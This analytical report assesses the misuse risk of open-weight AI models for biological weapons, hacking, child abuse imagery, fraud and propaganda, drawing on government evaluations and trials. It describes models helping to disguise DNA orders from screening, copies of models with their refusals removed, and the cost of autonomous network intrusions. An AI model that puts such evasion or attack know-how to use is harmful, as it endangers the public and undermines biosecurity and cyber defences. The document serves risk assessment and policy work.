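People who doubt that AI advice could lead to a biological weapon often point to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably would take weeks to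 months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure would take years. They argue that the simplest routes to biological harm need only the basic skills.

As evidence, they note that American universities awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022. Most of those students had teachers, so the figure is weak evidence of what a loner could learn. Active Site's trial gives better evidence. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected novices to find difficult. But so few people could measure liquids accurately at first that the organisers added an easier standard on the second day, and only about 6% of participants completed the core sequence. Basic skills are a weak barrier, but combining them in a long procedure is still hard.

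Step-by-step troubleshooting could weaken this barrier, because a novice can describe a failure to a model and ask what to try next. AISI found models significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. If that holds for unfamiliar failures, a model could replace some of the judgement that takes years to acquire. The computing is cheap. The 1.4 million tokens that Active Site's heaviest user went through in eight weeks would cost at most $21 at Kimi K3's list price. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% never uploaded a picture. The benefit seems to depend on asking good questions, which novices may learn with practice.

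Advice helps less with obtaining materials and equipment. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, so its study did not test whether they could set up a laboratory or obtain materials themselves. Its success rates are therefore higher than a lone actor should expect if he has to do both, though he might have more time than the study's eight weeks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* expects expertise and physical work to keep limiting lone actors even when they have AI help. An organised group can do more with the same advice because its members can share skills and equipment. An employee who already has access to a laboratory may need very little help from a model.

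Automated laboratories could eventually reduce the need for hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turns ordinary written requests into DNA experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals. Turner cautions that the work doesn't show that novices could use such a system for anything dangerous. A commercial automated laboratory could also screen its customers and refuse suspicious experiments, which is harder to do with a model on someone's own computer.

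### Screening DNA orders

Some routes to a biological weapon require DNA that a supplier makes to order. Suppliers can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This defence works wherever the attacker got his plan, because a plan from a copy of Kimi K3 with its refusals removed requires the same order as one from a library. Suppliers can also improve their screening after a model's release, and they may report a suspicious order to the police.

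If DNA screening stops nine orders in ten, the attacker's chance of success falls to a tenth of what it was, which would more than cancel a fourfold increase from AI. Screening protects less if he can find a supplier that doesn't screen, and not at all if he has another source for the pathogen. It also does nothing about ordinary chemical weapons.

Models might also help attackers evade the screening. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on ten tasks that required disguising a sequence from screening software while keeping it recoverable. Kimi K3 did best, with an average score of 46.2%, and produced the only attempt that all three AI judges considered perfect. Beam averaged 27.9%, but 51.6% when only the best of its three attempts at each task counted. A persistent attacker might benefit from a model's best attempt, although each rejected order would increase the risk of getting caught.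 Nobody ordered any DNA, and real suppliers may use different software and check their customers as well, but the scores are high enough that suppliers should test their screening against new open-weight models.

### Expected deaths and early warnings

The trials estimate how much a model helps one person. To decide whether a release is acceptable, an assessor also has to estimate how many people would try to use that help and what would happen if one of them succeeded. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, attempted this in 2025 for open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing them would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than limiting that ability to well-protected closed models.

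Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of an enormous disaster. Greenblatt put the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought the models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points:

30 million deaths × 0.1% a year = 30,000 expected deaths a year

To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt stressed that the estimate was very uncertain and depended heavily on how many people with at least slight competence would try. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, used well, was capable enough to count. Active Site's later result makes that less likely when an ordinary novice uses o3, but today's open-weight models are stronger.

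Despite this estimate, Greenblatt did not want people worried about AI takeover to campaign against such releases. He thought open weights would help outside researchers make AI safer and make the public more aware of its dangers. He thought these benefits probably outweighed the deaths. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models, so most of the research benefit could come from releasing smaller ones. Greenblatt also wanted developers to remove virology from the training data and push for better screening of DNA orders.

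Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is more relaxed about biological attacks, though he does not mention Greenblatt's estimate. He expects small AI-assisted attacks to come before very large ones, because most bioterrorists are incompetent and the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale. He thinks governments would panic and ban open weights as soon as an attack killed two people, and he would rather wait for that reaction than use political influence to push for a ban now.

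Greenblatt's figure could be right even if most attackers are incompetent, because one extra pandemic every few hundred years would produce it even if the typical attack killed nobody. The disagreement is mainly about whether a small attack would come first and prompt governments to act in time.

Alexander concedes that attempts may be too rare to give a warning while AI is improving so quickly. How serious this problem is depends on the number of attempts and the length of time between slightly dangerous and extremely dangerous models:

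chance of at least one warning = 1 − e^(−attempts per year × years available)

With one year available, the chance of a warning is 39% if there is one noticeable AI-assisted attempt every two years and 98% if there are four a year. Alexander expects attempts to become more frequent as AI makes them easier, and he thinks AI-assisted hacking will alarm governments anyway. Greenblatt thought an early, widely reported incident might inspire imitators, which would make a warning more likely but also increase the number of attacks.

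A warning is also less useful for open-weight models than for closed ones. A government can order a company to restrict its service, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Alexander's approach therefore works only if the first small attack comes before anyone has published a model that could help with a very large attack.

Greenblatt's estimate assumes that closed models would have effective safeguards and that novices' success with AI would lead to real attacks. If closed models gave the same help, open weights would account for fewer of the deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Even if every such outbreak became a pandemic, that doubling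 would add Greenblatt's 0.1 percentage points only if the yearly chance of an outbreak was already about 0.1%.

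## Cyberattacks: which parts are cheap and which need many runs

A hacker needs no laboratory or DNA supplier, and an AI agent can do much of the work. Checking whether a step has worked is also quick. Inference therefore makes up more of the cost in hacking than in biology, and it can cost anywhere from a few cents to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers a rule of thumb for estimating it. On AISI's own hacking tasks and a set of programming tasks from METR, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. The table applies this to Kimi K3. The low figures assume every token is stored input, at 30 cents per million, and the high figures assume every token is output, at $15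 per million.

| Task | Tokens | Cost at K3's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a piece of code | 1 million | $0.30 to $15 |
| One attempt on a weakly defended network | 100 million | $30 to $1,500 |
| One attempt to find unknown flaws in each of 1,000 programs | 50 billion | $15,000 to $750,000 |
| A campaign of several weeks against one defended target | 10 billion | $3,000 to $150,000 |

The last two rows are illustrations based on 50 million tokens per program and a few billion tokens per week. All four rows show the cost of trying, which may be far below the cost of succeeding.

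### Help with code

Almost anyone can afford AI help with writing or debugging code, but in 2025 it did little for people who couldn't already hack. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) describes an earlier RAND trial in which novices and more technical users had up to eight hours to solve hacking challenges. The chatbots of August 2025 gave them no statistically significant uplift, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

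The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used simple prompts with no real hacking knowledge in them, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The models were newer than those in the human trial, so the improvement did not come entirely from using an agent. But an agent carries out its own advice, which removes the problem that held back the novices in Active Site's biology laboratory.

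Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. In one case, a model saved time and money by using what a different model had left behind on a target, so a company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may be cheaper to attack the next time. Their challenges involved systems with known weaknesses and nobody defending them.

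Claude is a closed model, but open-weight models have since caught up with the version RAND used on short tasks of this kind.

### How far open models lag in hacking

The evidence for this comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a weakness in a website. The easiest suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suited specialists with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

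GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. The two kinds of test together put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking, so a model can evidently be close behind on individual skills but much further behind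 at combining them.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its bills may have differed.

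An attacker could buy about 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. This saves money on tasks the model can do, but if the model always gets stuck at the same point in an intrusion, more runs won't complete the intrusion.

### One intrusion into a weakly defended network

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to finish "The Last Ones" in tests reported by the British and American governments. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July 2026. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

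TechInformed notes that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3's average of step 17 does not mean it was halfway to a successful attack. K3's safeguards did not stop any of these attempts.

If K3 succeeds once in ten attempts, and each attempt uses the full 100 million tokens, then:

expected tokens per success = 100 million ÷ 0.1 = 1 billion

At Moonshot's list prices, a billion tokens cost $300 if they are all stored input and $15,000 if they are all output. The actual cost is probably much closer to $300, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step and writes comparatively little. GLM-5.2's bill of $46 for 100 million tokens is consistent with this. If 95% of K3's tokens were stored input, 4% new input and 1% output, the average price would be about 56 cents per million tokens, and a success would cost about $555. An actor with $1,000 could then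 pay for 18 runs, with an 85% chance of at least one success.

The success rate is much less certain than the price per run. One success in ten runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. A success could therefore take as few as two runs or as many as 400 on average, which at $56 a run is between about $125 and $22,000. An assessor can reasonably conclude that some weak actors could afford a success, but should not quote $555 as a measured cost.

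The test also made the attack easier than a real one would be. UK AISI and CAISI gave the model initial access to the network and deliberately left a route through it. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The two agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody had given it a way in. A real attacker would have to find that way in, perhaps by buying a stolen password.

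Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better on harder networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes AISI's "Doing Life" simulation of a small company network that follows basic security guidance and has antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password and has to get in through a vulnerable website. K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did.

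These results show that an attacker can now download a model that sometimes gets past ordinary antivirus software, but there were too few attempts to show that K3.1 Pro is the better hacker. A successful run cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). If failed runs cost the same, each success cost about $140 on the basic network and $420 on the harder one, including failures. Failed runs may well cost more, since a model that never finishes can use its whole budget of 200 million tokens.

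Moonshot said in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), but the model could still complete these attacks and refused none of them. The reduction may have affected skills that AISI's simulations don't test, or K3.1 Pro might have scored even higher without it.

### What a larger token budget buys

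AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, an increase of about 5.4 points per doubling.

An attack method with a higher success rate can still use more tokens per success. In this example, the short runs use 40 million tokens per success (2 million ÷ 0.05), while the long runs use about 167 million (50 million ÷ 0.3). An attacker with little money would do better with many short runs if he could retry freely.

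But short runs can't solve every task. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult tasks fell at first as budgets grew, because more runs lasted long enough to succeed. It then rose, because the extra tokens mostly went to runs that had already gone wrong. An attacker would need to do some experimenting to find the budget with the lowest cost per success.

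Researchers have not yet found a token budget at which hacking ability generally levels off. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, counted a model as levelling off if, at its current rate of improvement, ten times as many tokens would raise its score by less than one percentage point. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models they studied were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million.

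The other two stopped improving with more tokens. Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from April 2026, had already completed most of the steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an older version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. That version completed the attack in three of ten attempts and reached step 22 on average. Published scores for "Mythos Preview" disagree because the later version is, according to Epoch AI, much stronger.

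All the models in these studies were closed, so the exact curves may not apply to K3. The testers also told the models whether they had succeeded. An intruder can often tell, because he knows whether he got into the machine, but someone looking for a subtle flaw may not be able to.

A test with a small token budget can make a release look safer than it is. AISI estimated the length of tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14. Even a weak actor can afford the larger budget, since runs at that limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

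### Searching for unknown flaws

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. If nobody else knows about the flaw, the attacker can use the exploit against every organisation that runs the software.

Kimi K3 was poor at writing exploits. ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap was wider for the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it for an average of 20. With only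 41 attempts, K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 9%.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests on a copy of Kimi K3 that the company ran on its own machines. K3 solved several individual technical problems and became the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. In open-ended searches for new flaws in real software, it made progress but produced no confirmed finding.

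A large search need not be very expensive. At AISI's average of about $10 for a 50-million-token run, one run on each of 1,000 programs would cost $10,000, and 100 runs on each would cost $1 million. A small group with $50,000 could pay for the smaller search, while the larger one would fit the budget of a rich ransomware gang, a security company or a government. The searcher must also work out which of the reported flaws are real. MindFort, a company that sells security testing, points out that a model reading code may report that an attacker could reach a flaw, but confirming it requires testing the running application.

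K3 was therefore limited by its ability rather than by computing power. AISI did not test its successor, K3.1 Pro, on writing exploits, so an assessor cannot assume that the July results apply to it.

### Defended targets and long campaigns

Good security stops today's open-weight models far more reliably than limited computing power does. AISI's hardest simulated network, "Zero Energy", has stronger protections than the others and no planted route for an attacker to find. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed to break in on all 12 attempts.

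AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two newer closed models from OpenAI broke into the network on every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave it a head start. Still, K3.1 Pro failed to break into the same network in all 12 of its attempts, so a harm that looks expensive today may need only better weights, not a larger budget.

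Active defenders change the calculation because they make failed attempts costly. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of success, and after each failure there is a 50% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. His chance of ever getting in is:

0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%

Without defenders, he could keep trying until he succeeded. With them, unlimited free tokens would not raise his chance against this target above 18%.

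A criminal who doesn't care which company he robs can move on to the next one. He averages 1.8 runs per target and succeeds against 18% of targets, so each success still takes an average of ten runs, the same as with no defenders. Monitoring therefore protects the organisation that has it much better than it protects organisations in general, though it still makes the criminal find a way into each new network and risk leaving evidence behind.

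An attacker who wants one particular well-defended target can't switch to an easier one. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that a full operation can take an expert weeks or months, which by AISI's rule of thumb means billions or tens of billions of tokens. At K3's prices, a campaign that uses 10 billion tokens and has a 5% chance of success costs between $60,000 and $3 million per success. The 5% is an assumption, because nobody has published a success rate for an open-weight model against an actively defended network. Irregular does mention a group of autonomous agents that recently sustained a multi-day intrusion from start to finish. Most weak actors still lack both the money and the patience for such a campaign, and they have easier targets.

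### What criminals have used

Criminals have used both open-weight and closed models, but it is hard to tell from public cases which they prefer. In the break-ins at South Korean banks, the attacker's tool ran on a DeepSeek model, but it is unclear from public reports how much of the work the model did. A skilled person may have chosen the targets and helped when the tool got stuck. If so, the case is weak evidence of what a novice could achieve.

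Anthropic's September 2026 report describes attempts to misuse Claude, a closed model. As with terrorist plots, similar use of an open-weight model on a criminal's own or rented machine is much less likely to be discovered.

The tests are better evidence of what a criminal would gain by switching to an open-weight model. AISI turned off the safeguards on the closed models it tested, but customers use those models with the safeguards on. It tested K3.1 Pro as released, and the model refused nothing. So for hacking, the lag of four to seven months overstates how far a criminal with an open-weight model is behind one with a closed model.

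Price also favors K3, since Claude Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, more than three times as much, according to MindFort. But when an intrusion costs a few hundred dollars and can bring in a large ransom, a criminal will probably care less about price than about which model works and whether anyone is watching.

### The defenders' head start

If a closed model gains a dangerous ability first, defenders with access to it have several months to prepare before an open-weight model catches up. In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would match the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. That uncertainty was partly resolved when K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, matched the closed model Mythos 5 about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held, but that the abilities open-weight models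 gain after it have become more dangerous.

If open-weight models catch up with closed ones a few months sooner, many more systems are still exposed. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw, the developer takes a month to fix it, and each month after that 30% of the remaining users install the fix. If an open-weight model can find the same flaw seven months after the closed model did, 12% of users are still vulnerable (0.7^6). If it takes only four months, 34% are (0.7^3), almost three times as many.

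Defenders benefit only if they can use the closed model and act on what it finds. Anthropic gave the stronger version of Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. But Martin reports that in June the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. A defender outside the United States may therefore have had to wait for K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of similar ability. K3.1 Pro helps that defender but gives them no head start, because attackers got it on the same day.

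Many defenders don't need the best model. When AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, every one found something worth fixing. AISI thinks almost any recent model would be useful for this. That helps small organisations, but it weakens the case for counting their gains as a benefit of each new open-weight release, since they could have started with an older model.

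Ordinary precautions, such as installing updates and restricting who can access what, also work against attackers, whichever model they use. Despite them, K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on "Doing Life", but it failed all 12 on the better-protected "Zero Energy". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models, which can already break into "Zero Energy", during 2027. The centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

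## Sexual images, fraud and propaganda

One successful break-in with an open-weight model can cost a few hundred dollars in tokens. A fake sexual image, a scam message or a propaganda article costs a few cents at most, and a home computer can produce any of them. Open weights affect these three low-compute harms very differently, because closed services refuse most requests for sexual images of children but readily write friendly messages and political articles.

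### Sexual images of children and of people who did not consent

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). That was 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

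The trend is less smooth over a longer period. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 date from 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, while the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600 before rising again in 2026. IWF analysts think some offenders switched from making images to making videos. The counts also depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports, and they exclude anything that stays on a private computer.

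Open image models matter so much here because when a model runs offline, nobody checks the request, the picture or the customer, and because users share versions adapted to depict a particular person. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts found 202 adapted models on one dark web forum in December 2025, including some that depicted known abuse victims and child celebrities. Unlike a modified copy of Kimi K3, these models run on the recipients' home computers.

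The IWF found that open models "remain the tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. Some offender forums warn members against cloud services, and ban those who try to use them, because a company might trace the activity to a person. Stephen Casper, a researcher on AI safeguards at MIT, considers sexual deepfakes one of the first areas in which AI has done widespread and devastating harm. But his evidence about offenders' tools in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* comes from the IWF, so it does not independently confirm the IWF's finding.

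The forums probably give a better picture of committed offenders than of teenagers who want a fake nude of a classmate. Twenty girls aged 11 to 17 came forward in a 2023 Spanish case as victims of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images. In South Korea in 2024, Telegram networks spread thousands of fake sexual images of people at more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. More than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

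Someone who uses an app like this never downloads any weights, but the app's operator may have built it on an open model. An assessor who counts only people who run models themselves would miss that harm. To attribute it correctly, the assessor would need to learn which model each popular app uses, perhaps from investigators who have seized its servers. Closed services may also deserve some of the blame, since the IWF's chief executive complains that some companies have launched image tools without adequate safeguards.

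The surge in videos is the best evidence that new open releases can give offenders new abilities as well as secrecy. Several open video models came out in 2025, and offenders started using them immediately. The IWF thinks the releases may have contributed to the rise but has not measured their effect. Extra searching is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because reports containing realistic AI material rose only about two and a half times, from 193 to 491, while videos rose more than 260 times. But a single report can contain a large collection, and closed video tools were improving over the same period.

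The main obstacle may have been skill, and it was never computing power. According to the IWF, many of the most realistic images come from people with powerful hardware who have spent months learning to make them. But newer applications produce abusive images with very little effort. A release that makes the work easier could therefore increase the number of offenders, even if the most realistic images look no better.

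Websites can still take images down, and Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to produce child abuse images. Such a law gives the police grounds to act without banning general-purpose image models, but it cannot stop someone whose computer the police never examine.

Children are also reporting more suspected fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

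### Fraud and cloned voices

A fraudster has to find victims, win their trust, persuade them to pay and move the money before a bank stops it. OpenAI divides scams into a "ping", a "zing" and a "sting", meaning the first contact, the emotional pressure and the taking of the money. A language model helps mostly with the first two. The saving depends on how much of the gang's time those steps take:

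largest possible increase in attempts = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work that AI takes over)

Suppose a fraud gang spends 40% of its working hours writing and translating. If a model did all of that instantly, the same people could make at most 1.67 times as many attempts (1 ÷ 0.6). If the model also held the conversations with victims, and so did 80% of the work, they could make up to five times as many (1 ÷ 0.2). These shares are invented, and nobody seems to have published good figures for real gangs, but the difference suggests that a chatbot that can keep a victim talking for weeks matters more than one that writes a better first message.

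Closed services already provide both kinds of help. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes a scam operation, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate messages and create fake senders. A second network, based in Cambodia, posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the network's members combined their own ChatGPT prompts with an automated chatbot.

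Refusals do little against this kind of use, because a request to translate a flirtatious message looks the same whether or not the sender is a criminal. OpenAI caught these groups by examining patterns across accounts. A fraudster who switches to an open-weight model therefore gains little writing ability, but he no longer has to worry about the provider closing his accounts.

The effect of AI on phishing is easier to measure. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 participants into four groups and recorded how many clicked a link in an email. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails and 54% for emails that human experts tailored to each recipient. It was also 54% when AI searched the web for facts about each recipient and wrote the emails without human help. When a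 person helped the AI, the rate was 56%.

With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54% could reflect a true rate anywhere from roughly 35% to 73%, so the trial can't establish that AI is exactly as good as an expert. It is still strong evidence that tailored emails draw more clicks than generic ones and that AI can do the tailoring. The trial measured only clicks, which don't always lead to stolen money. A victim may notice a strange login page, or the bank may stop the payment.

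The AI system in the trial used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both closed models. Today's best open-weight models are far more capable overall, so they can probably do the same work, but criminals could already use closed models for it. To measure what a new open-weight model adds to phishing, researchers would need to repeat the trial, sending one group emails written by that model and another group emails written by the best closed service with its safeguards on.

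Investigations give only a partial view of which tools fraudsters choose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a phishing group that asked ChatGPT about automating more of its work with DeepSeek, which suggests that some criminals consider using open-weight and closed models together. OpenAI knows this only because the group asked ChatGPT. The company also reports that people use ChatGPT to spot scams more often than to commit them, but one fraudster's conversation can produce messages for thousands of victims, so the number of conversations doesn't show which use has the larger effect.

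Cloned voices are a harder case than text because a service can require proof that the speaker agreed. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, examined six voice-cloning services in 2025 and found that four had no technical means of confirming consent. The user could just tick a box. Some of these companies may have tightened their rules since, but at that time a fraudster hardly needed an open model to imitate a victim's grandson.

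Open voice models are also plentiful. Hugging Face hosted 5,670 text-to-speech models on 26 May 2026, according to CSIS, though many may not be able to imitate a particular person. If every commercial service began to verify consent, fraudsters could turn to these models, and open weights would account for much more of the harm than they do now.

A scammer with a convincing fake voice still has to reach the right victim at the right moment and get them to pay. Families can agree to call back on a known number, and banks can delay unusual transfers. These precautions work equally well whether the voice comes from a closed service, an open model or a skilled human impersonator.

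### Propaganda and the shortage of attention

Producing text is even less of an obstacle in propaganda. A hundred articles of 1,500 words each come to about 200,000 tokens, which cost $3 at Kimi K3's price, not counting drafts and reasoning. Reaching readers is much harder. In LAist's 2024 coverage, Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said AI let propagandists produce and translate more but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

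Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 are a good test of this claim. The operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

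OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. It put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The same people used the same service for both, so differences between AI models can't explain the gap. The operators reached more people when they used an audience that somebody else had built.

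AI did improve the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. This is one expert's judgement rather than a comparison with similar articles written by people, but it is a plausible case of real uplift, though from a closed model.

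The operators of the Russian campaign used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. According to one of the reports, the operators had impersonated a Peruvian education authority by email and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report about one such event prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament.

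OpenAI placed this operation in Category 5, the highest rating it has given. The operators claimed credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are poor evidence of their influence. Still, the scheme worked through a fake email address and a historical quarrel, neither of which required much AI.

At least two influence operations appear to have used open models. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, found that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, was probably writing articles with two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8b that had been modified to remove their restrictions, and running them on its own machines. A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a gaming computer. Far better open-weight models were available by the time of the report, so the network's operators apparently didn't think they needed the best writing.

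Recorded Future found CopyCop's methods "broadly unchanged", with only marginal improvements to its reach, resilience and credibility. Red Hot Cyber, summarising the same research, adds that the network's impact remained significant compared with other Russian networks. According to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*, CopyCop had already begun to attract attention in 2024, when it started posting targeted material by human writers alongside its AI-generated articles. Running its own model let it avoid Western AI companies, but there is no sign that this brought it many more readers, and nobody has published a direct comparison of its audience before and after the change.

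*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) uncovered the other operation, a network of at least 686 X accounts that posted AI-written replies about American elections. The accounts appeared to use ChatGPT at first. By June 2024 they had moved to Dolphin, a smaller downloadable model designed to avoid restrictions like ChatGPT's, according to RSN's *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*. Freedom from those restrictions is the more obvious reason for the switch, though cost may have played a part. A smaller model would have been a strange choice if the operators had only wanted better writing.

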